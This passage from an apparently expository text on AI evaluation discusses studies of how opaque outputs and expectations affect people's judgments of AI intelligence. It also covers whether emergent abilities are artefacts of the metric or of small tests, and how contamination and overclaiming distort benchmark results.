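Ehsan and colleagues don't report how many people reasoned like this, and the group as a whole did not rank the numbers robot as the most intelligent. The researchers suggest that its air of mystery made up for its unpopularity on the other questions. But people who noticed that the robots moved identically might also have ranked them more or less at random because they had to choose an order, which would also have left the three robots level.

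The study is also weak evidence that training in AI makes people more impressed by numbers. The students favoured the numbers robot more than the other group did across all five questions, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how they ranked its intelligence (p = 0.178, so a gap this large would appear fairly often by chance). The groups did differ in how they ranked the action robot's intelligence, with the students ranking it lower.

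The numbers were both incomprehensible and mathematical, so we can't tell which property impressed people. A follow-up study could help separate the two by adding a robot with labelled Q-values and another that displayed text in a language none of the participants could read.

The rationale robot did best overall. When the researchers pooled both groups and all the questions, its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the action robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the numbers robot. The AI students ranked the rationale robot first for both understandability and intelligence, so being easy to understand did not make a robot seem unintelligent. Ehsan and Riedl (2021) write in *Explainability Pitfalls* that these students judged the least understandable robot to be more intelligent, but that is true only in comparison with the action robot.

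Ehsan and Riedl also point out that nobody intended to deceive the participants. The researchers did not expect the numbers they displayed to raise anybody's opinion of the robot. A company could deliberately use the same effect to make a product look clever.

### Finding AI magical without rating it as more capable

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in a study of 1,000 people that those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable. We would expect the reverse if ignorance of how AI works raised people's estimates of what it can do.

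Participants took a 17-question test of their knowledge of AI. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", how much awe they felt, and how capable an AI algorithm was of seven tasks, including composing a song and piloting a plane. With each extra correct answer, the average score for finding AI magical fell by 0.13 points and the score for awe by 0.14, while the capability rating rose by 0.07. Someone with 16 correct answers would therefore be expected to find AI about one point less magical than someone with eight, but to rate it about half a point more capable.

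People who knew less about AI were more afraid of its effect on humanity, but slightly more interested in AI products and services. Tully and colleagues think they were more interested because AI seems magical to them when it does something that appears to need a human quality, such as a sense of humour. A further study of 1,006 people fits this explanation. Those who knew less were more inclined to choose AI over a person for tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, and less inclined to do so for other tasks.

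These are correlations, and people who do badly on a test of AI knowledge may differ from others in many ways. In one of the studies, they also tended to do badly on a test of history, biology, geography and literature. But the results show that awe and estimates of capability can move in opposite directions. As Weizenbaum expected, people who knew more about AI found it less magical, but contrary to his expectation, they didn't dismiss it as a curiosity.

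### Explanations that made no difference

Two experiments tested whether adding an explanation changes how intelligent a system seems. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a post from the site with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant either only summarised the post or also labelled its topic and checked facts. About half of the participants also saw a panel explaining why the assistant had produced its outputs.

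The explanation made almost no difference to how intelligent the assistant seemed. The estimated standardised effect was -0.018 (p = 0.770). Participants who saw three functions noticed that the assistant could do more, but this didn't reliably make it seem more intelligent. Mao and colleagues designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it might have missed a small one. About a quarter of the participants who saw the explanation later said there hadn't been one.

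In an earlier experiment, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (*Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2022) showed 92 people short videos of two simulated robots playing a complicated version of noughts and crosses. Both robots chose their moves with the same trained network. In two of the three groups, one robot gave reasons for its moves while the other only announced them. People found the robot that gave reasons more lively and human-like, but their ratings of its intelligence and competence were not reliably higher.

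The evidence is mixed. Mao and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study in which people thought a system was more intelligent when it was more transparent. We would expect the opposite if mystery were the main reason systems look clever.

None of this really tests Weizenbaum's claim that a program loses its magic when people see the procedure that produces its outputs. In the noughts-and-crosses experiment, the robot's explanations came from 12 hand-written rules that found a plausible justification for a move after the network had chosen it. The panel on Reddit showed a short rationale that the researchers had prepared in advance. An equivalent for ELIZA would be a message saying that it had asked about your father because family relationships are important. That message would leave the magic intact, but seeing the rule (0 YOU 0 ME) might not.

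### Expectations that come with the label "AI"

People are sometimes impressed by an AI system that doesn't exist. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would behave as investors, and told them that some came from AI, some from astrology and some from personality psychology. Participants rated the validity of the predictions attributed to AI at about 5.1 out of 7. They rated those attributed to personality psychology about the same, and those attributed to astrology 0.66 points lower than the AI ones.

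The 5.1 figure is the estimate for women with a bachelor's degree who received a positive prediction, not an average for everyone. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower, so flattery seems to have mattered more than whether the source was AI or astrology. Lee and colleagues found that people who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI ones too. They found no reliable sign that an analytical thinking style made people less likely to believe the predictions.

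Expectations can also affect how well people think they have done a task. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told participants that an AI would watch them through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit their stress level. There was no AI, and the difficulty never changed. In an experiment with results from 75 people, participants expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 in both cases (61.2% with the sham AI and 60.8% without it). Afterwards, they still believed they had done better with the AI.

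In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that helps patients because they expect it to. By analogy, Kosch and colleagues call their result a placebo effect of AI.

Their other experiment compared two sham systems, one of them easier to understand. Some participants read that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. Others read about the webcam and a neural network, but not how the network chose the puzzles. Only participants given the simple rule had reliably higher expectations than people who expected no help. The difference between the two sham systems was not reliable, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer a system they can follow, but it also doesn't support the idea that they expect more from a mysterious one.

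A warning may not remove these expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some participants that an AI system was untested and unreliable and had made previous users perform worse, and told others that it was reliable and improved performance. Again there was no AI. Among 64 people, both groups expected to do better with the system on a letter-recognition task, and an online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. They also found signs that people took in information faster when they thought the AI was switched on, so a sham system may sometimes improve real performance.

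These experiments show that people can have high expectations of AI before seeing it do anything. Most of the experiments were not designed to test whether inscrutability causes those expectations, and the one that came closest did not find that it does.

### Why incomprehension impresses some people and puts others off

The anthropologist Dan Sperber described a "guru effect", in which readers judge a text profound because they can't understand it. This seems to contradict a 2006 finding by the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer that readers thought writers who used needlessly complex language were less intelligent.

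There is a similar conflict over AI. Some participants in the robot experiment admired numbers they couldn't understand, yet *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) mentions lower trust as one of the problems that opacity can cause. Michael Yeomans and colleagues reported in 2019 that people were reluctant to let a computer recommend jokes, even though it predicted their tastes better than other people could. This was partly because they thought human recommendations were easier to understand.

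The results could be consistent if people's response to a difficult text depends on what they already believe about its source, as with the strange moves by Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Readers who admire the author will tend to assume that the text is too advanced for them, while readers with no reason to admire the author may blame the writing.

This could explain why unlabelled numbers impressed the AI students, who had spent a term learning that such numbers often come from a sensible method. It might also explain why a warning had so little effect on people's expectations, since one paragraph of bad news may not outweigh years of hearing that AI is powerful.

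Researchers could test this explanation by showing one group of people an incomprehensible answer and another group a clear one. They would tell half of each group that the answer came from a leading laboratory's newest model, and the other half that it came from a student's first attempt at building one. If the explanation is right, incomprehensibility should raise the rating of the laboratory's model and lower the rating of the student's. None of the experiments described here varied both the reputation of the source and the clarity of its output.

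Some of the conflict may also arise because researchers asked about different things, such as intelligence, magic, capability and trust. A patient might believe that a diagnostic program is cleverer than any doctor, but refuse to let it choose a treatment because nobody can explain its recommendations to her. She would sincerely rate it high for intelligence and low for trust.

Some people reason from "I can't understand it" to "it must be intelligent", and a few say so openly. But there is little evidence that most people do, or that making a system harder to understand generally makes it look more capable, though critics of the inference sometimes assume so. An evaluator can't safely predict whether an observer will overestimate or underestimate a system, so slightly discounting every enthusiastic report won't correct the error.

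### Keeping the impression out of the assessment

Evaluators can't stop themselves from having impressions, but they can arrange their work so that these don't affect the result.

One precaution is to write down predictions before a demonstration that are specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "It will answer at least 15 of these 20 tax questions correctly, but will miss both of the ones about foreign income." The evaluator can then check whether the system exceeded expectations. Without a written record, an evaluator can easily feel surprised by something they would have predicted with a little more thought, as Turing admitted about himself. The participants in the puzzle experiment gave a number in advance, so their expectations could be compared with what they achieved.

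Written predictions also guard against dismissing a system too quickly. Suppose an engineer says that a customer-service program "only matches keywords". The evaluator can write down messages that a keyword matcher should mishandle, such as "I don't want a refund, I want a replacement", and then send them. A program like ELIZA might respond only to the word "refund" and fail. If the customer-service program answers correctly, the engineer's description was wrong or incomplete, and the evaluator shouldn't mark the program down on the basis of that description.

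The person who scores the outputs should not know which system produced them. For example, an evaluator might collect answers to the same 100 questions from a new model, an older model and a human clerk. A colleague then removes the names, puts the answers in the same format and shuffles them. The scorer marks each answer against criteria written beforehand. If a system also displays its reasons or impressive numbers, the colleague should remove these and have them assessed separately. The three robots in the boulder field made the same moves, so someone who scored only the moves would have had to give them the same mark.

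This kind of blinding can fail because a scorer may recognise a model by its style. The evaluator can check by asking the scorer to guess where each answer came from. With three equally common sources, a scorer who can't tell them apart should be right about a third of the time, so one who is right 80% of the time isn't scoring blind.

It also helps to put a simple rule-based program through the same assessment. Suppose users of a new counselling chatbot give it an average of 5.8 out of 7 for how well it understood them. That score would mean much less if other users, who had read the same introduction, gave an ELIZA-style program 5.2. Most of the score would then reflect what people bring to such a conversation, and the evaluator should look at the difference of 0.6. The simple program's workings are also well known, so nobody can attribute its score to hidden abilities.

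A test of whether an AI system helps people do a task should compare it with a sham system that is given the same description. Suppose workers solve 60% of cases without help, 64% with a sham assistant and 70% with the real one. Of the ten-point improvement with the real assistant, four points come from the workers' expectations and six from the assistant itself. Kosch and colleagues recommend controls of this kind, which are standard in medicine but rare in research on how people use computers. They searched a large library of computing research for work on placebo effects and found 27 publications, only four of which compared a working system with a sham one. They also found that a sham AI changed people's opinions of their performance without changing the number of puzzles they solved, which is a good reason to count correct answers as well as ask for opinions.

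Ratings of intelligence should never serve as a measure of capability. The three robots in the boulder field had the same capability, yet 96 students who had studied the underlying method ranked one as more intelligent than another. Mao and colleagues found that people who thought the assistant was more intelligent also trusted its ability more, so the ratings could still help a developer predict which users will accept its output without checking it, a tendency called automation bias.

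Evaluators can ask people to predict a system's performance rather than rate its intelligence. Ambsdorf and colleagues had participants bet on which robot would win each game. Evaluators can check a bet against the result of the game, which they can't do with a rating of intelligence.

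## Checking whether a sudden new ability comes from the metric

Most scores for AI models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule called a metric. Sometimes the score stays near zero as developers build larger models, then shoots up, and nobody can explain why. Some metrics produce jumps like this even when models improve steadily, so an unexplained jump isn't enough to conclude that the largest model has become intelligent in some new way.

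### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many of these jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

One example is a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, then rose well above chance. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Scores made similar jumps on unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

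These jumps were surprising because language models usually improve predictably. Researchers use formulas called scaling laws to forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of training data. Wei and colleagues wrote that there were few compelling explanations for the jumps, which they compared to phase transitions such as water freezing.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report that influential people moved from talking about emergent abilities to "emergent intelligence". They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us". But Hinton was describing how well computers acquire knowledge, not jumps in test scores.

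### Two meanings of "emergent"

People call an ability emergent when nobody could have predicted it from smaller models, but also when nobody deliberately trained the model to have it. Wei and colleagues define the term by unpredictability, but they also point out that developers had not explicitly included the tasks they discuss in the models' general training.

An ability can emerge without special training and still improve gradually. GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, without special training, yet Wei and colleagues note that scores rose smoothly and predictably with model size. Sudden improvement can also occur on a task the model was trained to do. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network only on one artificial puzzle. Its error stayed level for long stretches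 of training and then fell sharply.

A graph of scores against model size can only help show whether an ability was predictable. It couldn't settle the well-known claim that a Google model taught itself Bengali, for example, because the answer depends on what was in the training data.

### How exact scoring turns steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric could explain many of the jumps. A language model writes its answers in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or digits. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model has a probability p of getting each one right. A common metric, exact match, gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the model's average score is p multiplied by itself L times:

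exact-match score ≈ p^L

The table shows what happens when an answer has ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact-match score (p^10) | Average number of tokens right, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 8 |
| 90% | 35% | 9 |
| 95% | 60% | 9.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9 |

Each row could represent a larger model than the row above. From the first row to the second, the number of correct tokens per answer rises by three, but the exact-match score rises by only 11 points. From the third row to the last, the number of correct tokens rises by less than one, and the score rises by 55 points. Someone who saw only the middle column might think the smallest model couldn't do the task at all, although it gets half the tokens right on average.

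Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. They assume that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights, N, increases:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The chance of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so the exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is about e^(−L × loss). The score reaches 50% when the loss falls to 0.69 divided by L, which is 0.69 for a one-token answer and 0.069 for a ten-token answer. If making a model ten times larger halved its loss, reaching 50% on the ten-token task would take a model about 2,100 times larger than reaching 50% on the one-token task. An ability could therefore seem to emerge at a much larger size just because the answers were longer.

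Krakauer and colleagues cite results for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the chance of getting a digit right is the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The improvement no longer looks sudden, because the rise from 43% to 93% took a model over 13 times the size.

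The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's mistakes cluster in a few answers, it will get more answers completely right than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a model with 90% of its tokens right could have 90% of its answers right instead of 35%, and there would be no artificial jump. Evaluators should therefore measure both token accuracy and answer accuracy instead of calculating one from the other.

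Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer right.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. With two options, a model gets no points if it gives the right answer a 49% probability and full marks if it gives it 51%. If many questions cross that threshold at about the same model size, the average score will jump.

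### Three tests of the explanation

In their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exactly correct answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct each answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. Since only the metric changed, this is strong evidence that the metric produced the jump on these arithmetic tasks.

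The second test used BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models. Only four of its 39 preferred metrics were associated with jumps that an earlier annotator had identified by hand, and two of those four, exact match and the standard multiple-choice score, accounted for over 92% of the cases.

The 92% figure would be unremarkable if, say, 90% of all the scores in BIG-bench used these metrics. But BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the jumps didn't show up under the other metrics. They also took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities a model assigns to the options, and the jumps disappeared there too.

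Some jumps may also be luck. With at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, there are some 88,000 combinations, and a few would probably look like sudden breakthroughs by chance.

For the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt new abilities. One set of networks compressed photographs and reconstructed them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The researchers then invented a metric that counted only reconstructions with an error below a cut-off, and with certain cut-offs, the larger networks suddenly seemed able to reconstruct images. They also tested networks that recognised handwritten characters, and produced a similar jump by giving credit only when a network got several characters in a row right.

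This third test shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. In an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more careful and explicitly does not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### Scores of zero on small tests

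A small test can make a jump look sharper by hiding the weak performance that came before it. A model that gets 0.1% of answers exactly right has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a 200-question test. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right and almost never score zero.

As a rule of thumb, a score of zero on n questions shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model's true score is below about 3/n. For 200 questions, that limit is 1.5%. If each answer has ten tokens and mistakes are independent, a model with a true score of 1.5% gets about 66% of its tokens right and could still score zero on the test.

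When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, all four GPT-3 models performed above chance, even with exact scoring. The smaller models had some ability to add and multiply, but the original tests were too small to detect it.

### When the exact answer is what matters

Exact scoring can still be the right choice. An account number with one wrong digit can't be used to pay a bill, even if the other nine are correct. If a model's exact-match score on such a task rises from 0.1% to 90%, the model has gone from useless to useful for that task, even if the underlying progress was gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want.

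The two kinds of metric have different uses. Someone deciding whether to let a model make payments needs to know how often it gets the whole account number right. A researcher trying to predict when the next model will be good enough should look at how often individual digits are right, because that shows progress earlier.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Other researchers looked for sudden improvements that the metric couldn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, and compared each model's loss with its performance on 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better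 than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved.

Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. The value of 2.2 isn't universal, because loss depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens, both of which Du and colleagues kept the same for the models they trained. Similar loss may not mean similar performance in other settings. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, a 2026 paper, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially on particular tasks.

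Du and colleagues also rescored the two exams using the probability that each model gave to the right option. This metric has no threshold, but the models still made no progress until the loss fell to about 2.2. They seemed to improve earlier on the Brier score, but that improvement was misleading.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each one 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it instead gives 70% to a random option and 10% to each of the others, it scores 1.02 on average. If larger models became less confident without learning any answers, their Brier scores would improve smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75. Du and colleagues found that before the threshold, their models' scores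 were no better than 0.75.

A smooth curve can therefore be as misleading as a sudden jump. An evaluator should check what score a model would get by guessing sensibly before treating the curve as evidence of gradual learning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the problem with a larger team in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024). They studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that a continuous metric such as the Brier score isn't enough to make performance predictable, because scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 10% and its closest rival 5%, and so answer correctly. A larger model might give them 20% and 25%, and so answer incorrectly even though it gives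 the right option a higher probability than the small model did.

On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the log probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training computation for about 90% of the questions. Once the researchers compared the right answer with the other options, the correlation was strong for only about 40%. This result limits the 2023 paper's suggestion that continuous metrics reveal smooth, predictable progress.

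### Luck in training

Researchers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. But two models of the same size can turn out differently, because each starts with different random weights and sees its training examples in a different order. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

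At many model sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they used a continuous metric, so exact scoring hadn't created them.

Suppose 20% of small models learn a task, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones. If a laboratory trains one model of each size, there is a 72% chance that its results will show a single switch from failure to success. That switch is equally likely to come between the small and medium models or between the medium and large ones. Two laboratories could therefore report that the ability emerges at different sizes, when in fact the share of models that learn the task rises steadily with size.

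Zhao and colleagues found something similar in larger language models. They replaced part of a model with random weights and trained it again on news articles and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times. With 500 million weights and 10% MMLU questions, some models scored near 0% on MMLU, far below chance (25%), because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. Others scored 25% or more. Models with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around chance or better. Some of the jump in MMLU scores therefore came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than learning subjects such as law or history.

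Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten training runs for each of five model sizes, the largest with 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model assigned to the right number stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive saved copies of the model. The timing varied between runs, but larger models tended to learn the task earlier, and some smaller ones never learned it.

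The researchers traced the leaps to changes in attention, the part of a model that controls which earlier tokens it uses. Copying the new attention patterns into the version saved just before a leap recovered most of the ability. The models were small and the tasks were simple, but the experiment shows that an abrupt improvement can come from a real change inside a model.

Such changes can be hard to see in an overall average. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples on which it improved at the same time. Some groups corresponded to particular digit positions, and a finer analysis of the weight changes also identified the skill of carrying a digit. Because the model learned these skills at different times, the many small jumps added up to a smooth curve.

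### What a jump says about intelligence

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that the metric and the size of the test can account for apparent jumps in arithmetic ability, and probably for many others. Their critics have shown that some changes are still abrupt when measured with continuous metrics, especially in individual training runs. These findings are compatible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers still don't know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

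Neither result measures how intelligent a model is. Two models might both get 80% of three-digit sums right, one from a family whose scores rose by a few points with each new model and the other from a family whose scores jumped from 8%. The two models have the same capability on this task, and the jump is only evidence about the smaller models. Likewise, finding a smooth curve behind a jump doesn't make the final ability any less real.

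Krakauer and colleagues go further and argue that a jump isn't even good evidence of emergence as scientists use the term elsewhere. On their view, a system has emergent properties when a simpler description of it still predicts what it will do, and this doesn't require any sudden change. Fluids are a standard example, because we can predict how water will flow from a few large-scale quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without tracking every molecule.

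Krakauer and colleagues also point out that a program might do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing loop, and then work perfectly. Nobody would call that jump in performance emergent. To show that a language model's ability is emergent in their sense, one would have to find a simpler organisation inside the model that explains the ability. They consider the existing evidence suggestive but incomplete.

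Krakauer and colleagues separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as using a few compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems. A calculator has many capabilities but can't adapt one of its procedures to a new kind of problem. The researchers call emergent intelligence unproven in language models, though someone who defines intelligence by results alone could reasonably disagree. Their definition puts no limit on what models can do, and they expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed those of humans.

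### Predicting abilities from smaller models

If an ability seems unpredictable, it matters how hard anyone tried to predict it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). The other tasks included some with sudden breakthroughs, some on which larger models did worse, and some with very noisy results or no trend. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study and followed a clean scaling law in another.

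More recent forecasts have done better under certain conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than the ones it had studied, with an average error below 3 percentage points. But it fitted its formula only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance, so the result doesn't show that anyone can predict an ability before it appears.

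Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed that harder problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave extra training on a task to models that did no better than chance at it, and the ability appeared in smaller models than usual. By varying the amount of extra training and extending the trend, they accurately predicted, in some cases, whether models trained with up to four times more computation would have the ability without extra training.

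A forecast can also be accurate without explaining anything. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts other models' scores from their earlier results and their losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. But because the forecaster is itself a neural network, its predictions don't make the other models easier to understand.

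An ability can still appear in larger models after scores have stayed flat. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Wei and colleagues recount that PaLM, a much larger model from Google, later did better than chance without the significant design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

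The model size at which an ability appears can also fall. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Better training data may have been one reason. A claim that only models above a certain size can do a task therefore applies to particular models and training methods, and may soon be out of date.

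### How to check a reported jump

Suppose a developer tests three models of increasing size on 50 customs forms with ten fields each. The models fill in 0, 1 and 30 forms without a mistake, and the developer announces that the largest model has suddenly acquired the ability to handle customs paperwork.

The evaluator should first score the same saved outputs with several metrics and plot the results side by side. If the models get 50%, 70% and 95% of individual fields right, the announcement is misleading. With independent mistakes, those rates would produce about 0, 1 and 30 perfect forms out of 50, which is what the developer saw. The largest model is much more useful than the others, but its gain in field accuracy over the second model is about the same as the second's gain over the first.

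The average over all ten fields could still hide a jump in one of them, so the evaluator should report each field separately. For example, the models might always have been good at names and addresses, while their accuracy on tariff codes went from 2% to 4% to 90%, which would be worth investigating. The evaluator should also check that the change persists with reworded instructions and on different types of form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length work on the theory of deep learning, recommends such checks, along with evidence about the mechanism inside the model.

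Next, the evaluator should use more forms. Fifty are too few to distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds 3% of the time, since the second has about a 22% chance of scoring zero. With 1,000 forms, that second model would get about 30 right. The graph should show the uncertainty around each score, particularly scores of zero.

If possible, the developer should also train the smaller models several times from different random starting points and report every result, not just the average or the best. Five runs may not be enough. If 20% of runs learn the task, there is a 33% chance that all five will fail, and with ten runs there is still an 11% chance that all will fail. If repeating the largest run costs too much, the developer should state that its result comes from a single run.

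Finally, before anyone tests the next model, the evaluator should write down a forecast based on the existing models and how they made it. The forecast might be that the next model will get 97% to 98% of fields right, and therefore 74% to 82% of forms. A model that gets 80% of forms right has done what the evaluator expected, even if nobody can explain how it reads a tariff code. If it gets 99% of forms right, the forecast was wrong, and the evaluator has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

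## Ruling out simpler explanations of a high score

A score records that a system gave certain answers to certain questions. People who report it often make broader claims, such as that the model "knows law" or "can do a programmer's job". They overclaim when they state more capability than the evidence supports, and underclaim when they state less.

To guard against overclaiming, an evaluator looks for simpler ways to get the same score. In the earlier example, 90% of able networks passed a test and 5% of unable ones passed by luck, so a pass raised the chance that a network is able from 10% to 67%. If half of the networks saw the answers during training, and every network that saw them passes, then 95% of the able networks pass, but so do 52.5% of the unable ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 1.8, and a pass raises the chance only to 17%. The test now barely distinguishes able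 networks from unable ones, even though their abilities haven't changed.

People usually have to test an inscrutable model to find out whether it memorized an answer or worked it out, because they can't read this from the network's workings.

### What the model had already read

In 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* showed a Google model answering questions in Bengali. The reporter, Scott Pelley, said that it had "adapted on its own" to a language it was not trained to know. BuzzFeed News identified the model as PaLM and reported that the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell had objected. She pointed out that, according to Google's paper, Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's training data. That share is small, but the collection is very large. Every 100 billion words would include 26 million in Bengali, or about 260 novels of 100,000 words each.

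Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in Bengali and English, and had then picked up translation and question answering by itself, without anyone training it to do either. This may well be true, and it would still be impressive, but it is a much narrower claim than the one viewers heard. A Google vice president had also told the programme that the model could now "translate all of Bengali". Emily Bender of the University of Washington asked what that meant and how anyone had tested it. Google could have answered both questions by reporting a score on a specified set of Bengali sentences.

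The programme presented the case as a mystery about AI, but the most important fact was in a paper that Google had already published.

Two years later, OpenAI staff confused finding an existing solution with producing a new one. Thomas Bloom runs a website listing the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the confusion through three posts in October 2025. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had "solved" one of the problems by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Finally, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

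Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom explaining that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers, so the ten discoveries Weil reported were actually ten useful references.

Some critics then understated what the model had done, since finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed is a real capability. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own, although Bubeck's post had made clear that the solution was an old one. Anyone who concluded from the episode that AI couldn't solve open problems would also have been wrong within a year.

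Public benchmarks are especially prone to what researchers call contamination, in which the questions or answers get into the training data. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, and a model solves a task if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and advises other developers to stop too.

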